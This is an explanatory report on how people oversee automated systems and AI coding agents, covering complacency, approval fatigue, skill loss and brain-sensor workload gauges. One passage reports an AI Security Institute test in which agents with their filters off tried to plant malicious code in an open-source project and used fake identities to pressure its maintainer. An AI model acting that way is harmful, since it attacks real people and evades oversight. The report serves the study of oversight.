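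In their model, how much attention a person gives depends on the person, the situation and the automation. Someone who tends to trust machines, has three jobs to do and is using software that has behaved consistently all week is at high risk of missing errors. These influences also change one another over time. Each hour in which nothing goes wrong gives the operator more reason to turn to other tasks, and while she does, she is less likely to notice an error that would make her start checking again.

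Parasuraman and Manzey found that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention, and that simple practice does not overcome it. They also concluded that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias, which can affect the decisions of teams as well as individuals. Both complacency and automation bias affect experts as well as novices.

These findings cast doubt on several common safeguards. The EU's AI Act relies partly on overseers being aware of automation bias, but telling people about a bias is a form of instruction, which may not prevent it. The Act also requires two people to confirm a biometric match, which helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes. If both have seen the same confident result, they may well make the same mistake. The conclusion about training may be too sweeping, though, because practice at a task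 is different from practice at catching an automated system's mistakes. A person who has already caught several may have learnt where to look.

### More automation and worse failures

The risk also depends on how much of the work the software does. Jamieson and Skraaning, two human-factors researchers, discuss a meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues (2014) of 18 experiments that compared lower and higher degrees of automation. The degree of automation is higher when software handles more of the stages of a task (collecting information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out) or does more within each stage.

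The meta-analysis ranked the conditions in each experiment and calculated the correlation between degree of automation and performance, on a scale from −1 to 1. While the automation worked, performance tended to be better with more automation (0.51). When it broke down and people had to do the task by hand, those who had been using more automation tended to do worse (−0.34). Their situation awareness also tended to be lower (−0.29).

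The trade-off was much steeper when experiments compared software that only informs people with software that also selects an action. Across this boundary, the correlation with routine performance rose to 0.68 and the correlation with performance after a breakdown fell to −0.90. A plausible reason is that people must keep track of the situation to choose an action themselves. A coding agent is well past this boundary, because it chooses a command and the user only permits or refuses it.

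These numbers show how consistently the results pointed in one direction but give little indication of how large the losses were, because the analysis ranked conditions by whether they differed significantly. Only nine of the 18 experiments measured what happened after a breakdown, and the −0.90 comes from a subset of six at most. Jamieson and Skraaning also doubt that anyone can use such data to predict performance in a reasonably complex system, because they think the behaviour of complex systems, unlike that of simple ones, emerges from the whole and is essentially unpredictable. Their argument is a good reason not to apply −0.90 to a power station or a team of coding agents, though it gives less reason to expect the trade-off to disappear there.

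### The loss of skill

A person who notices a failure must still know what to do about it. Bainbridge argued that operators lose this knowledge under automation because manual skill deteriorates without use. An experienced operator who has spent years monitoring an automated plant may have become an inexperienced one. An inexperienced operator who takes over can make a process swing back and forth around its target, and then struggles to tell whether the plant is faulty or her own correction was clumsy. She also needs more skill than usual because something is already wrong when she takes over.

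Knowledge of how the plant works also fades. People retrieve it efficiently only if they use it often, and they develop it by acting and seeing the result, for which classroom lessons are a poor substitute. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, and that later generations would never have the chance to acquire those skills.

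Even a skilled operator needs to know the current state of the process. Manual operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. An operator who has to take over suddenly has no time to do this. The automation may also have hidden the early signs of trouble by compensating for them until it no longer could. A coding agent can similarly hide a corrupted database by writing a workaround for every symptom.

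Bainbridge thought that checking the computer's decisions was impossible in any case. Designers install the computer because it decides faster and takes more into account than a person can, so nobody can check in real time that it is following its rules correctly. A person can only judge whether the results look acceptable. If she must check the details, the computer has to use methods and a speed that she can follow, even if it then works less efficiently.

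She recommended regular practice at controlling the plant by hand or, where that was impossible, on a simulator. She added that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators so rarely intervene. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a later review of three fields, found that technology had become faster and more reliable but that the ironies remained.

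### When is it sensible to check less?

Inattention is not always a defect, because checking takes time, and a person who checks a reliable system as often as an unreliable one wastes some of it. An overseer is complacent only if she checks less than the frequency and severity of errors warrant.

For a single action, the calculation is short. Let p be the probability that the action is harmful, d the probability that a check would catch the harm, L the loss if nobody catches it, and c the cost of checking. A check is worth making if

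p × d × L > c

Suppose an engineer's time costs $120 an hour and she can read a command in five seconds, which makes c about 17 cents. If a destructive command would cost $10,000 and reading it catches the danger 80% of the time, she should read each command if more than about one in 48,000 is destructive. If the worst outcome would cost only $5, she should read each command only if more than about one in 24 would cause it. So she is right to skip some prompts, but she needs skill to tell which ones.

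A different calculation applies to something that runs continuously, such as the gauges in the flight simulator or an agent that works all night. Suppose that faults arise at random at a rate of λ per hour, and that each causes damage worth D per hour until someone finds it. If the overseer checks every T hours, a fault lasts T/2 hours on average before she finds it. As long as faults are rare, the cost of checking and damage together is roughly

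c/T + λDT/2 per hour

which is lowest when

T = √(2c / λD)

The table applies this to an overseer whose checks take 45 seconds and therefore cost $1.50 each.

| Average time between faults | Damage per hour until found | Best interval between checks |
|---|---|---|
| 100 hours | $1,200 | 30 minutes |
| 400 hours | $1,200 | 60 minutes |
| 100 hours | $120,000 | 3 minutes |
| 400 hours | $120,000 | 6 minutes |

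When a system becomes four times as reliable, the overseer should check it half as often, not a quarter as often. She should still check a very reliable system often if its failures would cause serious harm.

The flight-simulator participants did not adjust in this way. One group's software missed three and a half times as many faults as the other's. The square-root rule fits only loosely here, since the simulated faults disappeared after ten seconds, but it implies that this group should have looked at the gauges nearly twice as often. Their detection rates show no sign that they did. The low rates alone don't prove that people checked too little, because the researchers set no penalty for missing a fault and had told everyone to focus on the other tasks. Neglecting the gauges may therefore have been partly reasonable, but failing to adjust to the software's error rate is harder to justify.

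The testers in Anthropic's study also risked little, and it was reasonable for them to grow more confident as harmless prompts accumulated. But those prompts were weaker evidence than they may have seemed. If one command in 17 were dangerous, a person would still see 50 harmless ones in a row about 5% of the time. To be similarly confident that fewer than one in 48,000 is dangerous, she would need to see roughly 144,000 harmless commands in a row. Real users have other evidence about an agent, such as its developer's test results, but their experience of a single session is not enough to justify ignoring a rare and very harmful error.

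The formula also doesn't specify who bears the loss from a missed error. An engineer who skips a check saves her own time, while her employer or its customers may bear most of the loss. Her rate of checking can then be sensible for her but much too low for everyone else. An approval also isn't necessarily a check. If she clicks after half a second, c and d are both close to zero, and her click is recorded as a human decision even though she didn't make one.

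### Approval fatigue

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) calls it approval fatigue when people who face many prompts stop paying close attention to what they approve. It gives an approval rate of 93%, below the 97% the company reported in August 2026. Neither figure proves fatigue, because most commands are harmless and an attentive user would approve them too. The test with planted commands is stronger evidence, because refusals became rarer as a session went on.

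Many users have stopped answering the prompts. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written at least one rule that lets certain commands run without asking. Many of these rules are so broad that they permit almost anything. About 62% of users had at some point switched off permission checks or told the tool not to ask again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. These users may have rationally decided that the prompts were not worth their time, but an organisation that relies on the prompts as a safeguard has still lost that safeguard.

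Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions where users approved actions by hand, and in 2.4% of those where a classifier approved them. Users chose their own mode, and those who kept the manual prompts may have been doing riskier work, so the difference may not be due to the prompts.

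The classifier missed 116 of the 1,053 planted commands, and human testers caught six of those. Requiring a tester's approval as well as the classifier's would therefore have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. A person who saw only the few commands that a classifier flagged as doubtful might do much better, with fewer prompts to review and more reason to suspect each one. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to production systems, and concedes that someone who carefully approves every action may lose some safety by switching to the classifier.

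None of these figures shows how long users spend on each prompt. Review times would help distinguish an engineer who approves 97% of commands because she has read them from one who approves them by reflex.

### Does oversight degrade the overseer?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) extends Bainbridge's argument to AI agents. An overseer needs to know what the agent is doing, judge it critically and understand the subject well enough to spot a mistake. The paper argues that "oversight degrades the overseer" because people develop and keep these abilities by doing the work, which they increasingly hand to agents.

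Research into how experienced developers supervise coding agents suggests that some treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, or assume that code is correct because it passes its tests. Developers can also become so remote from the code that they find even simple problems hard to fix. Experts seem especially likely to rely too much on AI just outside their own field, for example when they write in an unfamiliar programming language. Newcomers may never acquire the skill that supervision requires.

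Mitchell and colleagues describe a danger that Bainbridge's control rooms did not have. Developers often train AI systems on human feedback, and may treat a user's approval as a sign that the agent did well. A tired user approves whatever is fluent and easy to skim. If developers then train the agent on her approvals, it will produce more confident summaries and simpler-looking plans, which make the next user less careful. This can happen without the agent intending to deceive anyone, because the training rewards whatever the user approves.

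Their position paper relies on evidence from other work, some of it indirect. One study they cite found reduced brain connectivity in people who used a language model to write essays, but this does not show that engineers become worse at catching dangerous commands. They present the training loop as a possibility and have not observed it in a deployed product. The case for lost skill is also stronger for people who stop doing a task altogether than for those who still do part of it.

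One objection they consider is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while keeping track of a long plan. They add that agents are changing too quickly for people to settle into good habits. This is a fair reply, but people could still adapt in a different way, by learning to ask for fewer and larger decisions.

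Mitchell and colleagues see better tools as part of the solution, including tools that make users commit to a view before they see the agent's. But an explanation helps only a reader who engages with it, and no interface can remove the fatigue of an overlong session. They therefore also want employers to enforce breaks, rotate staff between tasks, have people regularly do the work without AI, and avoid assigning oversight to anyone who benefits when the output is approved.

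Mitchell and colleagues also propose planting known errors in an agent's output and giving reviewers who miss them a rest or more training. Anthropic's experiment shows that such a test can reveal inattention that approval rates don't show. Planting errors would also make them more common, which might help keep reviewers alert. But a reviewer who doesn't know that an error was planted will blame the agent, so Bainbridge's warning about trust still applies. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is workplace surveillance and that employers could misuse it to rate staff.

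### A reviewer who refused

Human review does sometimes stop a harmful agent. *Incident Report* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a security test in which the institute deliberately gave agents open internet access and switched off their developers' misuse filters. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer, who decides which changes to accept. The maintainer recognised the code as malicious and refused it.

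The maintainer who reviewed this code was in a different position from an engineer approving her fiftieth prompt of the day. The proposal was unsolicited and came from a stranger, and none of the maintainer's own work was waiting on its approval. This is close to the separation of roles that Mitchell and colleagues recommend. The maintainer was also deciding on a whole proposed change, and people seem to exercise more judgement in decisions of that kind. One case cannot show which of these differences mattered, or how often other maintainers would have accepted the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but warned that in several instances harm was only narrowly avoided, through human vigilance and without a reliable technical barrier.

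The institute's own staff, who were on the loop, did not discover the unsanctioned behaviour until 28 July, three days after it began, when a general security monitor flagged unusual data leaving a test system. They had no monitoring designed to follow the agents as they worked. They ended every run and isolated the machines within about an hour of the alert.

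## Can sensors tell when an overseer is overloaded or has stopped paying attention?

Planting errors in an agent's work, as Mitchell and colleagues propose, exposes an inattentive reviewer only after she has missed one. A cognitive-state gauge could in principle warn before that happens. Researchers have reported accuracies as high as 99% for such gauges, but accuracy is usually much lower on a new day or a new task. Even an accurate gauge raises many false alarms if overload is rare.

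### From the scalp to an estimate

In *Keeping pilots in the loop*, Yiu, Ng and colleagues (2025) built a gauge to detect when a pilot has stopped following what the automation is doing. They call this state "out of the loop", although such a pilot could still intervene, so "disengaged" is a clearer word for it here. Twenty-four cadet pilots flew an Airbus A320 simulator from Hong Kong towards Fukuoka under three conditions: with autopilot and automatic thrust, with autopilot alone, and by hand. The researchers analysed about an hour of cruise from each flight. Their work illustrates the steps that most EEG gauges share:

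1. Recording. Each pilot wore a headset with 32 electrodes, which pick up voltages of a few millionths of a volt from large groups of neurons that are active together.
2. Removing artefacts. Blinks and tense jaw muscles produce larger voltages than the brain does. The researchers kept only frequencies between 1 and 45 hertz (cycles per second), used an algorithm to split the recording into separate sources, and deleted the sources that looked like eye or muscle activity.
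3. Extracting features. They cut each recording into two-second windows, about 1,560 per flight, and calculated how strong the signal was in each of five frequency bands. They then drew the results as coloured maps of the scalp.
4. Training a classifier. A neural network received maps labelled with the flight condition they came from, and adjusted itself until it could predict the label. A second network learned to separate disengaged pilots from active ones within the fully automated flights.
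5. Setting a threshold. A classifier typically produces a score, and its designers choose the score at which the system reacts. A lower threshold catches more lapses but also raises more false alarms.

The labels in the fourth step determine what the gauge can learn. The first network learned to identify the kind of flight a window came from, not the pilot's mental state. For the second network, the researchers measured how quickly pilots touched a cockpit tablet when it occasionally turned red. They labelled slower responses as disengaged and faster ones as active, but a pilot who responds quickly may still not know how fast the aircraft is flying.

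*A Systematic Review of Ground-Truth Labeling and Prediction* (Das, Chowdhury et al., 2025) covers 75 studies of workload classifiers. About 55% of the studies took their labels from task difficulty or performance, and 28% from participants' own ratings, which people usually give only after the task. A classifier trained on one rating per session can at best distinguish hard sessions from easy ones, because the rating doesn't record when the person became overloaded.

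### What the signals respond to

The sensors differ in what they measure and in how soon a change appears. The times in this table are approximate:

| Signal | What it responds to | How quickly | What else changes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEG | Electrical activity of neurons near the brain's surface | Milliseconds, but a workload estimate needs a window of a second or more | Muscles, eye movements, fatigue |
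| fNIRS | Extra oxygenated blood flowing to an active region | Peaks after five seconds or more | Heartbeat, breathing, fatigue |
| Pupil size | Mental effort and arousal | Starts within about half a second, peaks after a second or more | Brightness of the screen and room |
| Heart rate | Stress, physical effort and sometimes mental effort | Seconds for the rate, often a minute or more for its variability | Movement, posture |
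| Skin conductance | Sweating caused by arousal | Starts after one to three seconds | Heat, emotion |

An overload that builds up over several minutes leaves time for even the slower sensors to detect it.

Most EEG measures of workload rely on the strength of particular frequency bands. *Windows into the mind* (Hamann and Carstengerdes, 2026), an account of cockpit research at the German Aerospace Center, describes the classic pattern. As a task gets harder, theta activity (4–8 hertz) at the front of the head increases, and alpha activity (8–13 hertz) further back decreases. It also notes that many experiments fail to find this pattern. Frequent switching between tasks affects alpha, and negative emotions affect theta. An engineer who supervises several AI agents switches tasks all day, so her alpha activity may be a poor guide to her workload.

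### The engagement index

The best-known formula for attention is the engagement index, which the NASA researcher Alan Pope and his colleagues proposed in 1995:

engagement = beta / (alpha + theta)

Each term is the signal's strength in one frequency band, and beta covers 13–30 hertz. The reasoning is that beta activity accompanies alertness, while alpha and theta accompany rest and drowsiness. If beta is 8 and alpha and theta are 10 each, in any unit of power, the index is 0.4. If the person relaxes and alpha rises to 15, the index falls to 0.32.

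The main objection to the index is that its developers assumed it was linked to engagement. Pope and his colleagues built a system that switched a task between manual and automatic control according to an index. They compared several candidate formulas and preferred this one because it behaved most like something the system could keep stable. This shows that the index changes with the kind of task. But manual control also involves more hand movement and different things to look at, so the experiment could not establish that the index measures attention to the task.

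Another problem is that theta tends to rise and alpha tends to fall when a task gets harder, and both are in the denominator. If theta rises from 10 to 14 while alpha falls from 10 to 6, the index stays at 0.4. The two changes are usually strongest at different places on the head, so they need not cancel exactly. But when Hamann and Carstengerdes had 35 people do a memory task at four levels of difficulty, they found that the index did not track workload at all. The index may still measure engagement, which is different from workload, but designers should not use it to detect overload without further evidence.

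### Twenty gauges in one experiment

In March 2003, DARPA brought 11 research groups together for four days to test 20 gauges on one task. *DARPA Augmented Cognition Technical Integration Experiment (TIE)* (St. John, Kobus and Morrison, 2003) describes the task as a simplified version of naval air defence. Participants watched aircraft on a screen for 15 minutes at a time and used fixed rules to decide which to warn and which to engage.

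The researchers varied the load in three ways. Each wave had 6 to 24 aircraft. Either 33% or 67% of these were possible threats, which required more decisions. In some sessions, participants also did a verbal memory task about the status of ships.

Eleven gauges responded to at least one kind of load. If none of the gauges had worked, about three of the 20 would still have passed one of three tests at the usual 5% level of significance, so chance cannot explain the result. But most gauges worked for some participants and not for others. For each participant, the researchers calculated the correlation between the gauge and the number of aircraft, and counted the gauge as at least moderately sensitive if the average correlation was above 0.3. A selection of the results appears in a later summary, *Overview of the DARPA Augmented Cognition Technical Integration Experiment*, by St. John, Kobus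 and colleagues:

| Gauge | Share of participants for whom it was sensitive |
|---|---|
| Mouse clicks | 100% |
| Pressure on the mouse | 100% |
| EEG, executive load | 100% |
| EEG, two vigilance measures | 63% and 75% |
| fNIRS, right and left | 63% and 75% |
| Pupil dilation | 57% |
| Brain response to error sounds | 50% |
| Skin conductance, two versions | 0% and 17% |
| Intervals between heartbeats | 0% |

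The threshold of 0.3 is lenient, because at that level the number of aircraft accounts for only 9% of the variation in the gauge. The samples were also small, and four teams tested different gauges on different people, so the ranking is rough.

The perfect score for mouse clicks shows how easily a sensor can measure the task instead of the person's mental state. More aircraft require more clicks, and the software already has a count of the aircraft on the screen. Similarly, an employer who wants to know how busy an engineer is could check her queue of unanswered requests before using electrodes.

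The gauges of arousal, which used heartbeats and skin conductance, detected none of the three kinds of load. This surprised St. John and colleagues, because scientists understand these signals better than most of the others. They suggested that the participants may have been busy without being stressed, since mistakes in the game had no serious consequences. They did not recommend abandoning these gauges, because real operators can face severe consequences. An engineer approving routine commands is probably more like the participants than like a naval officer under attack.

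Some of the gauges measured the brain's response to a particular event, such as a sound, and required the exact time of that event. The game supplied these times, but many real workplaces could not. The timing is easier to get when people supervise software agents, because the computer can record when each approval prompt appears.

The experiment tested overload much more thoroughly than inattention. Researchers varied the task's difficulty but did not deliberately make anyone drowsy or bored. A gauge that can tell whether a person is dealing with 6 aircraft or 24 may not detect when that person has stopped checking a screen where nothing is happening.

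### Set-up, calibration and drift

In the second phase of the programme, four industrial teams built complete systems for soldiers, vehicle drivers, missile controllers and drone operators. *DARPA Improving Warfighter Information Intake Under Stress* (Morrison, Kobus and Brown, 2006) reports that the teams' gauges identified the operator's state correctly at least 90% of the time. The best figure, 98%, came from a team led by Honeywell, which included the engagement index among its measures. But that team checked its attention gauges afterwards against moments in the scenario that it had expected to be demanding, and Lockheed Martin's team compared its gauge with busy periods it had designed into a simulation. The figures therefore measure how well the gauges matched the expected workload, and it is uncertain how closely each operator's actual state followed it.

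The practical lessons are more useful than the accuracy figures. Fitting the sensors took about an hour per session. Calibration took another 10 to 45 minutes per test run, and sometimes that long for each of several gauges. The results suggested that a working system would need calibration before every use. For about one participant in five, the relevant brain activity lay outside the frequency bands the researchers had set in advance. Filters trained on other people consistently gave worse results.

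The signals' frequency bands also appeared to shift after sessions of 40 minutes to three hours, so the filters or neural networks might need resetting. Morrison and colleagues call this anecdotal and could not explain it. If the drift is real, recalibration would be a serious burden in an ordinary job. An overseer who spent 20 minutes of every two hours on it would lose a sixth of her working time.

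Movement also made it hard for the teams to separate mental effort from muscular effort in soldiers and drivers. This should be easier with someone at a desk. Newer headsets with dry electrodes are quick to put on, although Yiu and colleagues note that they record slightly worse data. Even with these headsets, signals still differ between people and change over time.

Teams that fed data from all their sensors into a neural network did better than teams that kept to the original theory of each gauge. But they could not tell which aspect of mental activity had triggered the system or, in several cases, whether the triggering was related to the improvement in performance. An operator who doesn't know why her screen has changed may find the change disruptive.

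### Does 99% accuracy survive a new day?

Yiu and colleagues report that their classifier identified the flight condition correctly in 99.2% of test cases and distinguished disengaged from active pilots in 99.1%. They shuffled the data windows from each pilot's flights and set aside a tenth of them for testing, so the test data came from the same pilots and the same recordings as the training data.

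This matters because neighbouring EEG windows resemble each other for reasons unrelated to attention. *Best Practices in EEG Analysis* (2026) lists slow drifts in the signal, changes in electrical contact between electrode and skin, and the general state of the brain. Each pilot flew once in each condition, so a network can label a window correctly by recognising which recording it came from, without detecting anything about the pilot's attention.

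Schroeder, Fairclough and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of cross-validation choices on pBCI classification metrics*, measured how much the choice of cross-validation method can change a classifier's measured accuracy. They used EEG recordings of 74 people from three experiments with the n-back task, in which a person watches a stream of letters or numbers and reports when one matches the item n places earlier. A higher n usually makes the task harder. The classifiers had to distinguish two levels of difficulty, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

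When the researchers trained one type of classifier on the first block of the task and tested it on later blocks, it was 65.9% accurate. When they shuffled the windows before dividing them into training and test sets, its accuracy was 85.2%. Shuffling also gave it more training data, but that explains only a little of the gain, since doubling the number of training blocks raised accuracy to just 69.8%. Shuffling inflated accuracy less for simpler classifiers, so a shuffled test can make complex methods look better than simple ones even when they have no advantage in use.

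White and Power give even more direct evidence in *k-Fold Cross-Validation Can Significantly Over-Estimate True Classification Accuracy*. Schroeder and colleagues report that White and Power randomly reassigned the labels of half the blocks and accuracy in the shuffled test did not fall, so the classifier was evidently learning to recognise blocks. White and Power also found that keeping blocks separate can underestimate accuracy, so the lower figures are not exact either.

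In five randomly chosen examples, Yiu and colleagues found that slow brain waves, which are typical of drowsiness, counted towards the disengaged state. This is some evidence that their network learned something relevant, but a pilot may also become drowsier as a flight goes on, and five examples are too few to show what the network relied on across more than 100,000 windows. The 99% figure gives little indication of how well the gauge would work on the same pilots' next flight.

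A 2021 competition tested whether classifiers could identify a person's workload from brain recordings made on a new day (Roy, Hinss and colleagues, 2022, *Retrospective on the First Passive Brain-Computer Interface Competition on Cross-Session Workload Estimation*). Fifteen volunteers each completed three sessions, a week apart, of tasks much like the joystick, fuel and gauge tasks in the complacency experiments. Competitors received labeled recordings from the first two sessions and had to identify three levels of workload in the third. The best of the ten entries was right 54% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Three entries did no better than chance, although they had performed very well when their developers tested them on the first two sessions.

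The competition is now five years old, and methods have improved since. *DARE-EEG* (2026), a general-purpose EEG model, uses the competition's recordings as one of its benchmarks. But recordings from a new day are still harder to classify. *EEG-Driven Decoding Framework for Passenger Hazard Perception in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2026) tried to detect from passengers' EEG whether they perceived danger. Every classifier did worse when the test recording came from a different day, and the best reached a balanced accuracy of 77%. Balanced accuracy averages the scores for dangerous and safe situations, so guessing would give 50%.

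A classifier's accuracy on the people it was trained on doesn't show how well it will work on new people. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) demonstrates this with simulated EEG data from 30 people. A classifier scored 97% when windows from the same person could appear in both training and testing, but 71% when tested only on people it had never seen. In the review by Das and colleagues, real classifiers averaged 85.6% on people they had trained on and 80.3% on new people. These averages come from different experiments, with different tasks and numbers of categories, so the difference between them doesn't measure how much accuracy a single classifier would lose. Only 13 of the 57 studies that reported accuracy had tested new people. *ProtoGIB-Workload* (2026) reports an average improvement of about 5% over earlier methods on unseen people, including air traffic controllers.

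The most encouraging evidence comes from real flights. McGuire and Moshfeghi (2025), in *On Error Classification from Physiological Signals within Airborne Environment*, recorded nine commercial pilots doing tasks on a tablet while someone else flew the aircraft. A classifier used one second of EEG to decide whether the participant had just made an error. It was right 87.8% of the time in the air, and 86.8% when tested on people whose data had not been used to train it. Eye tracking reached 82.5%, but with only four participants, and the heart signal was close to chance at 51.5%.

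These results show that EEG can work despite the vibration and electrical noise of a small aircraft. They are less conclusive about mental state, because a missed warning or a hurried tap on the screen may occur in the same second as an error. Detecting an error someone has just made is also different from predicting that they are likely to make one.

Workload classifiers may struggle most with new tasks. Das and colleagues describe a classifier that was right 95% of the time within one level of task difficulty, 72% across levels and 54% across tasks. *Assessment of mental workload across cognitive tasks using a passive brain-computer interface* (Gallegos Ayala, Haslacher and colleagues, 2023) also reports that classifiers trained on one task do not generalise well to others. An engineer constantly switches between tasks such as reading a plan, approving a command and finding out why a test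 failed, so a classifier calibrated on a memory game may not be valid for most of her day.

| Work | Reported result | New people? | New day? | New task? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yiu and colleagues | 99% for flight condition and for disengagement | No | No | No |
| Schroeder and colleagues | 66% on later blocks, two levels | No | In one of three datasets | No |
| Roy and colleagues | 54%, three levels | No | Yes | No |
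| McGuire and Moshfeghi | 87% for errors | Yes | No separate test | No |
| Classifier described by Das and colleagues | 54% across tasks | No | No separate test | Yes |

None of these classifiers passed all three tests at once. Regular calibration can reduce the need to pass them, since a classifier that an overseer calibrates every morning on her own work does not have to generalise to other people or stay accurate from one day to the next. But calibration needs labels, and to provide them someone would have to know when she was overloaded.

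### Workload or fatigue?

A gauge can detect a real change in the brain that is then attributed to the wrong cause. Hamann and Carstengerdes designed two experiments to separate workload from mental fatigue. In one, they varied the difficulty of a memory task in a flight simulator but kept the session to about 45 minutes to limit fatigue. In the other, they kept the difficulty constant and extended the session to 90 minutes. They recorded EEG and fNIRS together in both experiments.

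By combining EEG and fNIRS, the researchers could distinguish all four levels of difficulty, which they could not do with either sensor alone. But the EEG signals from the front of the head that increased with difficulty also increased with fatigue, and the evidence on whether fNIRS could tell difficulty from fatigue was inconclusive. The study compared average signals across a group and did not test whether a classifier could recognise an individual's workload on a new day or task. The researchers concluded that, even under these controlled conditions, the signals showed rising demand but not its exact cause.

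Overloaded and drowsy people need different help. Software may help an overloaded engineer by taking away some of her requests, but doing the same for a drowsy one may leave her with even less to keep her awake. The two states can also mask each other in brain recordings, because workload tends to reduce alpha activity and fatigue tends to increase it. Someone who is both overloaded and tired may therefore show no change in alpha, and a system that relies on it would offer her no help.

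Hamann and Carstengerdes recommend adding information about the situation. A rise in frontal activity and heart rate during a system failure probably indicates workload. The same rise in frontal activity after several uneventful hours probably indicates fatigue. For someone supervising agents, useful context would include the length of the queue, the time since her last break and how quickly she has been answering. The computer's logs already contain all of this, so researchers should test how much a brain sensor adds.

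### How many alarms would be right?

Suppose an overseer is overloaded 5% of the time. A gauge raises an alarm in 90% of the moments when she is overloaded (its sensitivity) and stays silent in 90% of the moments when she is not (its specificity).

Out of 1,000 moments, she is overloaded in 50, and the gauge detects 45 of them. In the other 950 it raises 95 false alarms. Only 45 of the 140 alarms, or 32%, are correct. In general,

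share of correct alarms = p × Se / (p × Se + (1 − p) × (1 − Sp))

where p is the share of time she is overloaded, Se is the sensitivity and Sp is the specificity. With one estimate a minute over an eight-hour day, she would get about 22 correct alarms and 46 false ones.

| Time overloaded | Sensitivity | Specificity | Correct alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 90% | 32% |
| 5% | 80% | 80% | 17% |
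| 5% | 60% | 99% | 76% |
| 5% | 90% | 99% | 83% |
| 30% | 90% | 90% | 79% |

A stricter threshold, as in the third row, makes most alarms correct but misses 40% of the overload. The designer could instead require two alarms in a row. If the errors were independent and the overload lasted long enough, that would raise the share of correct alarms from 32% to 81%. But successive windows share the same drift and muscle tension, so an error in one is likely to recur in the next.

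This problem often doesn't show up in experiments because they use equal numbers of each kind of moment. McGuire and Moshfeghi did this, and when they tested their classifier on new people, about 87% of the moments it flagged as errors were errors. If errors occurred in only 2% of seconds, about 12% of the same classifier's alarms would be correct.

The harm a false alarm does depends on how the system responds to it. If the gauge only suggests a break, a false alarm is a brief annoyance, unless the overseer starts ignoring the suggestions. If it hands her decisions to software, a false alarm removes a capable person from the loop. Hamann and Carstengerdes draw a similar distinction for pilots. They say that detecting a change in demand may be enough for a system that only informs pilots, but a system that takes over tasks needs highly accurate data about the reason for the change. They also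 expect pilots to quickly lose trust in a system that intervenes when it shouldn't.

### Strain and understanding

Sensors are better suited to detecting a vigilance decrement than complacency or automation bias. If a pharmacist supervising prescription software becomes drowsy after an uneventful hour, her EEG and slower responses may well show it.

Complacency is harder to detect because a complacent person can be alert and working hard. In the flight-simulator experiments, a workload gauge could have shown that people were busy, but not that they were neglecting the one display that mattered. An eye tracker would help because it could show that the pharmacist never looked at a prescription, and so cannot have checked it.

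An eye tracker can provide good evidence that an overseer has not checked, but only weak evidence that she has, because people can look straight at something without taking it in.

A pharmacist showing automation bias may be rested, moderately busy and looking at the child's chart when she accepts an adult dose. Her workload and alertness may be no different from those of a colleague who read the same chart and correctly accepted a safe dose. Measuring her brain's response to errors might help if she has registered, even unconsciously, that the dose is wrong, but if she believes it is right, there may be no such response to detect.

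These gauges can detect when a person is strained or drowsy, and so in a poor state to judge, but meaningful oversight also requires her to understand what she is judging. Their most important limit as oversight tools is that none of the experiments above tested whether a sensor can distinguish a correct understanding from a confident mistake. A hospital could instead ask the pharmacist why a dose is safe for this patient, or occasionally plant an unsafe dose to see whether she catches it. Either check takes some of her time but tests her understanding directly.

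## Does help triggered by the overseer's mental state improve supervision?

A sensor that detects overload is useful only if something then changes. Adaptive automation makes that change automatically, taking over part of the work when the overseer seems to be struggling or giving some back when her attention seems to be drifting. Experiments have reported performance gains of several hundred per cent, but the largest gains come from comparing an aid with no aid, and a good aid can help people no matter what triggers it. Of the few experiments that have tested whether the timing matters, two suggest that it does. A third reports the same result, but its design cannot support that conclusion.

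### How the loop works

Suppose an engineer supervises 20 coding agents while a gauge estimates her workload. An adaptive system would work in a loop:

1. The gauge estimates her state from recent signals, such as the last 20 seconds of EEG.
2. A trigger rule compares the estimate with a threshold.
3. If the estimate is above the threshold, an aid switches on. For example, software holds back requests that aren't urgent.
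4. The task changes, because fewer requests reach her.
5. Her workload falls, the gauge registers the fall, and the loop starts again.

Engineers call this negative feedback because the system counteracts the person's overload or disengagement, giving an overloaded engineer less to do and a disengaged one more. Positive feedback would send the overloaded engineer even more requests. That would be undesirable at work, but researchers use it as a comparison.

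The loop is harder to interpret than a simple warning because the aid changes what the gauge measures. If the estimate falls after the aid comes on, the engineer may have recovered, or she may just have less to do and still be unable to cope with the full load.

### Five kinds of trigger

Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser (2009), in *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles*, list five ways to decide when an aid should switch on. Applied to the engineer, they might look like this:

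| Trigger | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Critical event | An agent asks to change a live database | Covers only events that the designers foresaw |
| Performance | The engineer has missed two planted errors | Reacts only after mistakes, and needs enough of them to judge |
| Physiology | Her EEG suggests overload | Raises false alarms and may not reveal the cause |
| Model | Software predicts that people do badly in their third hour | Treats everyone alike |
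| Hybrid | Her EEG suggests overload and more than ten requests are waiting | Misses cases in which the signals disagree |

Help triggered by critical events or models requires no sensor on the overseer, but it doesn't respond to how she is coping, as help triggered by her performance or physiology does. Physiological measures could also, in principle, give a warning before she makes a mistake. In practice, according to Morrison and colleagues, the systems DARPA funded in the 2000s were largely reactive, because the user had to be overloaded, or nearly so, before any help came.

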